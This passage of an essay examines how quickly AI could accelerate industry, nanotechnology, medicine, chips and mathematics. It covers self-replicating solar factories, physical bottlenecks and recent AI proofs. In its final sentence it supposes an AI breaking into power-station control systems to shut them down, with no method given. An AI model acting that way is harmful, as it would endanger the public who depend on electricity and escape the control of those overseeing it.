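The factories matter because fast growth gives them little time to make up for the energy used to build them. An aluminium smelting cell has to run for 16 days before the energy embodied in its output equals the energy used to build it. When the whole system doubles every 13 days, the average plant is about 19 days old.

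Transport between plants would slow the system further, but Binder finds that all four of his designs could still double in a month or less even with 12 days of delay at every link in the chain. Starting from one gigawatt and doubling every 16 days, the system would match the world's present power use of about 18,000 gigawatts in a little over seven months. Today's economy would have to supply the first gigawatt, the plants and the robots.

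Some materials would run short. At 18,000 gigawatts the panels would contain 1.6 million tonnes of iodine, about 50 years of current production by rough public figures. At 100,000 gigawatts they would use more iodine and caesium than the world's known reserves contain. Seawater contains far more iodine, and Binder expects other designs could do without caesium, but both solutions would need development or new plants.

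The best battery catalyst has been tested for only hundreds of hours, so nobody has yet shown that it would last a year. While the system is doubling every 16 days, only about one part in 3,000 would be more than six months old, so failures at that age would hardly slow its growth. But if the catalyst failed after three weeks, about 40% of it would be too old. The fallback is a simpler catalyst, which would lower the share of stored energy that the batteries return from about 55% to 50%.

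The most important assumption is abundant robot labour. Binder acknowledges that robots, chips and vehicles need longer supply chains than solar panels do, and that these supply chains might limit growth more than energy does. By his figures, if robots and computers replaced all workers but factories otherwise used current techniques, the economy would take at least about seven months to double. Free energy would shorten that only to about five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

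In AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, from August 2026, Binder argues that robots should be cheap. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This calculation measures financial return at today's wages and assumes the robot can do everything the worker did, so it doesn't establish how quickly robot factories could double their output. AI Frontiers' profile of Binder gives a slower rate for the whole economy of roughly one doubling a year without further breakthroughs.

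In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought describes a similar process in three stages and expects it to start later than an intelligence explosion and run more slowly. At first AI would direct human workers, which Forethought thinks could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories would then copy themselves about once a year, and nanotechnology might eventually do so in days or weeks. One fair criticism of Binder's work is that it shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This criticism appears in a note on the forum copy of *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder.

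### Delays that a better design can't remove

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that there are limits to what intelligence alone can achieve. He points out that cells and animals grow at their own speed, that some experiments have to follow others, and that even a brilliant scientist may lack the necessary data. Human institutions and the laws of physics add further limits. Amodei still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten.

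That is roughly a tenfold acceleration. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), likewise argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a decade. Cotra's forecast may require a much greater acceleration. If people working alone would need 50 years to develop molecular nanotechnology, a tenfold acceleration would cut that to five years. Developing it in one or two years would require a 25- to 50-fold acceleration.

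Covid-19 vaccines are a good test of how much time fast design saves. In January 2020, the American company Moderna settled on its design about two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. A better designer could have saved at most two days of those 11 months. Moderna still had to make the doses and run a trial of about 30,000 people until enough of them had caught the virus to compare the vaccine with a placebo.

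But vaccines had usually taken around ten years to develop. Governments and companies shortened the process by overlapping the trials and paying for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked. So most of the usual delay was not physically necessary. The speed also depended on decades of earlier research into the method Moderna used, a prerequisite that happened to be ready.

Chips also take a long time to make. A silicon wafer spends about three months in an advanced factory, going through more than a thousand steps. Ten improvements would take two and a half years if each depended on testing the previous one in a finished chip. Engineers avoid some of this delay by testing part of the process at a time. A new factory also takes years to build and equip, and the most advanced lithography machines come from a single Dutch company, ASML. Each machine contains mirrors so smooth that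 their bumps are smaller than an atom. A factory with a design for a better machine still couldn't build it without a way to polish the mirrors.

Some steps in building a plant would take time even if robots worked around the clock. Binder estimates that most of his plants would take two to three weeks to build, and those that run hottest up to five. The lining of an aluminium smelter has to warm up slowly or it will crack. Copper refining takes about a week because a stronger current would make the metal grow in spikes. These times are short, but Claude supplied many of the estimates, and nobody has built plants this way.

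The hardest part of molecular nanotechnology may be making the first machine. Scientists have been placing individual atoms with the tip of a microscope since 1989. A cube of diamond a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about 176 billion atoms, so assembling it at one atom per second would take about 5,600 years. A machine of a million atoms would take only 12 days if every atom went in the right place, and it might help build the next one. Whether nanotechnology is a year or several decades away therefore depends heavily on how simple the first useful machine can be, which nobody knows.

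Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that putting a working machine to use usually takes decades, because organisations and laws change slowly. When factories first replaced steam engines with electric motors, they gained little until their owners rearranged the buildings and the work around the motors. Narayanan's later essay *What will be left for us to work on?* describes efforts to make tests of AI agents cover the factors beyond raw capability that matter in real-world use.

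This argument is strongest for places like hospitals, where mistakes are dangerous and many people must agree to a change. Cotra's reply applies best to AI companies, which want to automate their own work and face few rules against it. A company building a new factory for robots would also have no old layout to rearrange, but it would still have to wait for its machines.

### How AI could shorten the wait

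An AI system could replace some experiments with simulations. Chemists already do this, but exact calculations are practical only for small molecules, so they use approximations. The most common is density functional theory, whose basic versions leave out van der Waals forces, the weak attractions between nearby molecules and surfaces. Those forces would matter a great deal in a machine a few hundred atoms wide. Chemists have developed corrections and check them against measurements, but few measurements are available for kinds of machines that nobody has built. AI might find a much better approximation, but somebody would still have to test it before trusting it on something new.

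Running experiments in parallel also saves time. Suppose one recipe in a million works, each round of tests takes a month, and each test can rule out a whole batch of recipes. With ten tests at a time, each round leaves a tenth of the recipes, so the search takes six months. With 1,000 tests at a time, it takes two months. If a simulation first eliminated all but 1,000 recipes, one month would be enough. More thinking or laboratory space couldn't shorten the search to less than a month unless someone found a quicker test.

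Existing supply chains might save even more, as they did for Fermi's team in 1942. An AI system that knew what every factory in the world could produce might choose a design that used standard parts, even if another design would perform better. People could order those parts and assemble them without waiting for robots. If the design needed a new industry, its builders would be in a position much closer to that of people in 1800.

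There may also be shorter routes to the same result. Living cells already build precise molecular machines by following instructions in DNA, and companies sell custom DNA to order. An AI good enough at designing proteins might get cells to make the first tools for nanotechnology, without anyone placing atoms one at a time. It is unclear whether proteins could work with hard materials like diamond. Amodei expects intelligence to find more of these routes over time, though he doesn't think they will remove every limit.

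Advanced technology would still need energy and materials. Binder points out that nanotechnology that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would need batteries and wires much like those in his solar design, so it would also take weeks to double. He can't rule out doubling in several days if it used all its power where and when it was generated.

### Mathematics needs much less

On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture, which dates in its modern form from 1939, was false. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Alpöge had followed a friend's suggestion and set Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to work on the problem during the football World Cup final.

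The conjecture concerns functions that take in several numbers and return the same quantity of numbers, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Such a function moves each point in space to another point. Its *Jacobian determinant* measures how much it stretches or shrinks the space around a point. If the determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, the function never folds or crushes space near any point, and the conjecture was that it could then always be reversed. Fable found this function:

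*F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = ((1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*), *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*), 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*)

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. But the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both go to (−1/4, 0, 0), as anyone can check by substitution, so you can't tell from the result which point it came from. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, gave a computer-checked proof dated the day of the announcement. The proof covers every dimension from three up, and the two-dimensional case remains open.

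Finding the function was much harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a typical function of this complexity would have to satisfy 1,299 equations for its determinant to be constant, with only about 120 numbers to adjust. He thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to succeed. Mathematicians could have checked the answer with pencil and paper in 1939, but the idea took another 87 years to arrive.

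In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a much more elaborate result, a proof of the 1991 *local smoothing conjecture*. The conjecture proposes a limit on how long waves can stay sharply focused. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's proof covers every dimension and also settles two other central problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. The model found the proof on 18 October, and by the next day OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

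These results needed few new physical prerequisites. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimated that finding solutions to ten open problems had taken about $2,000 worth of generated tokens. That excludes the cost of training the model, which took a great deal of computing power, but the chips for it were already running. In the latest-arrival model, mathematics has almost no building time (*B*) once someone has the right argument, and often no missing prerequisite either.

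Understanding a result can take longer than confirming it. OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. The Columbia University mathematician Andrew Blumberg told Mashable that a single counterexample teaches mathematicians much less than a proof of the conjecture would have. Tao explained why the function works after the answer was found, but mathematicians didn't need his explanation to know that the conjecture was false.

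Abrupt progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that chip factories or medicines will improve as suddenly. A proof checker can reject thousands of wrong arguments using little computation, and one correct argument is enough. Testing a bad medicine may take years and harm volunteers. Even when a chip design is correct, a factory still has to make millions of copies, whereas a proof only has to be produced once.

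Abilities that exist purely in software are closer to mathematics. A program can often be tested in seconds, and a better one can run on many existing computers the same day. AI's ability to write code, find security flaws and design circuits could therefore improve abruptly, although the need for large experiments may still limit AI research. Software can also have sudden physical effects where machinery is already connected to computers. An AI that learned to break into the control systems of power stations could shut the stations down without building anything, but it would still need steel, machines and time to build a new one.
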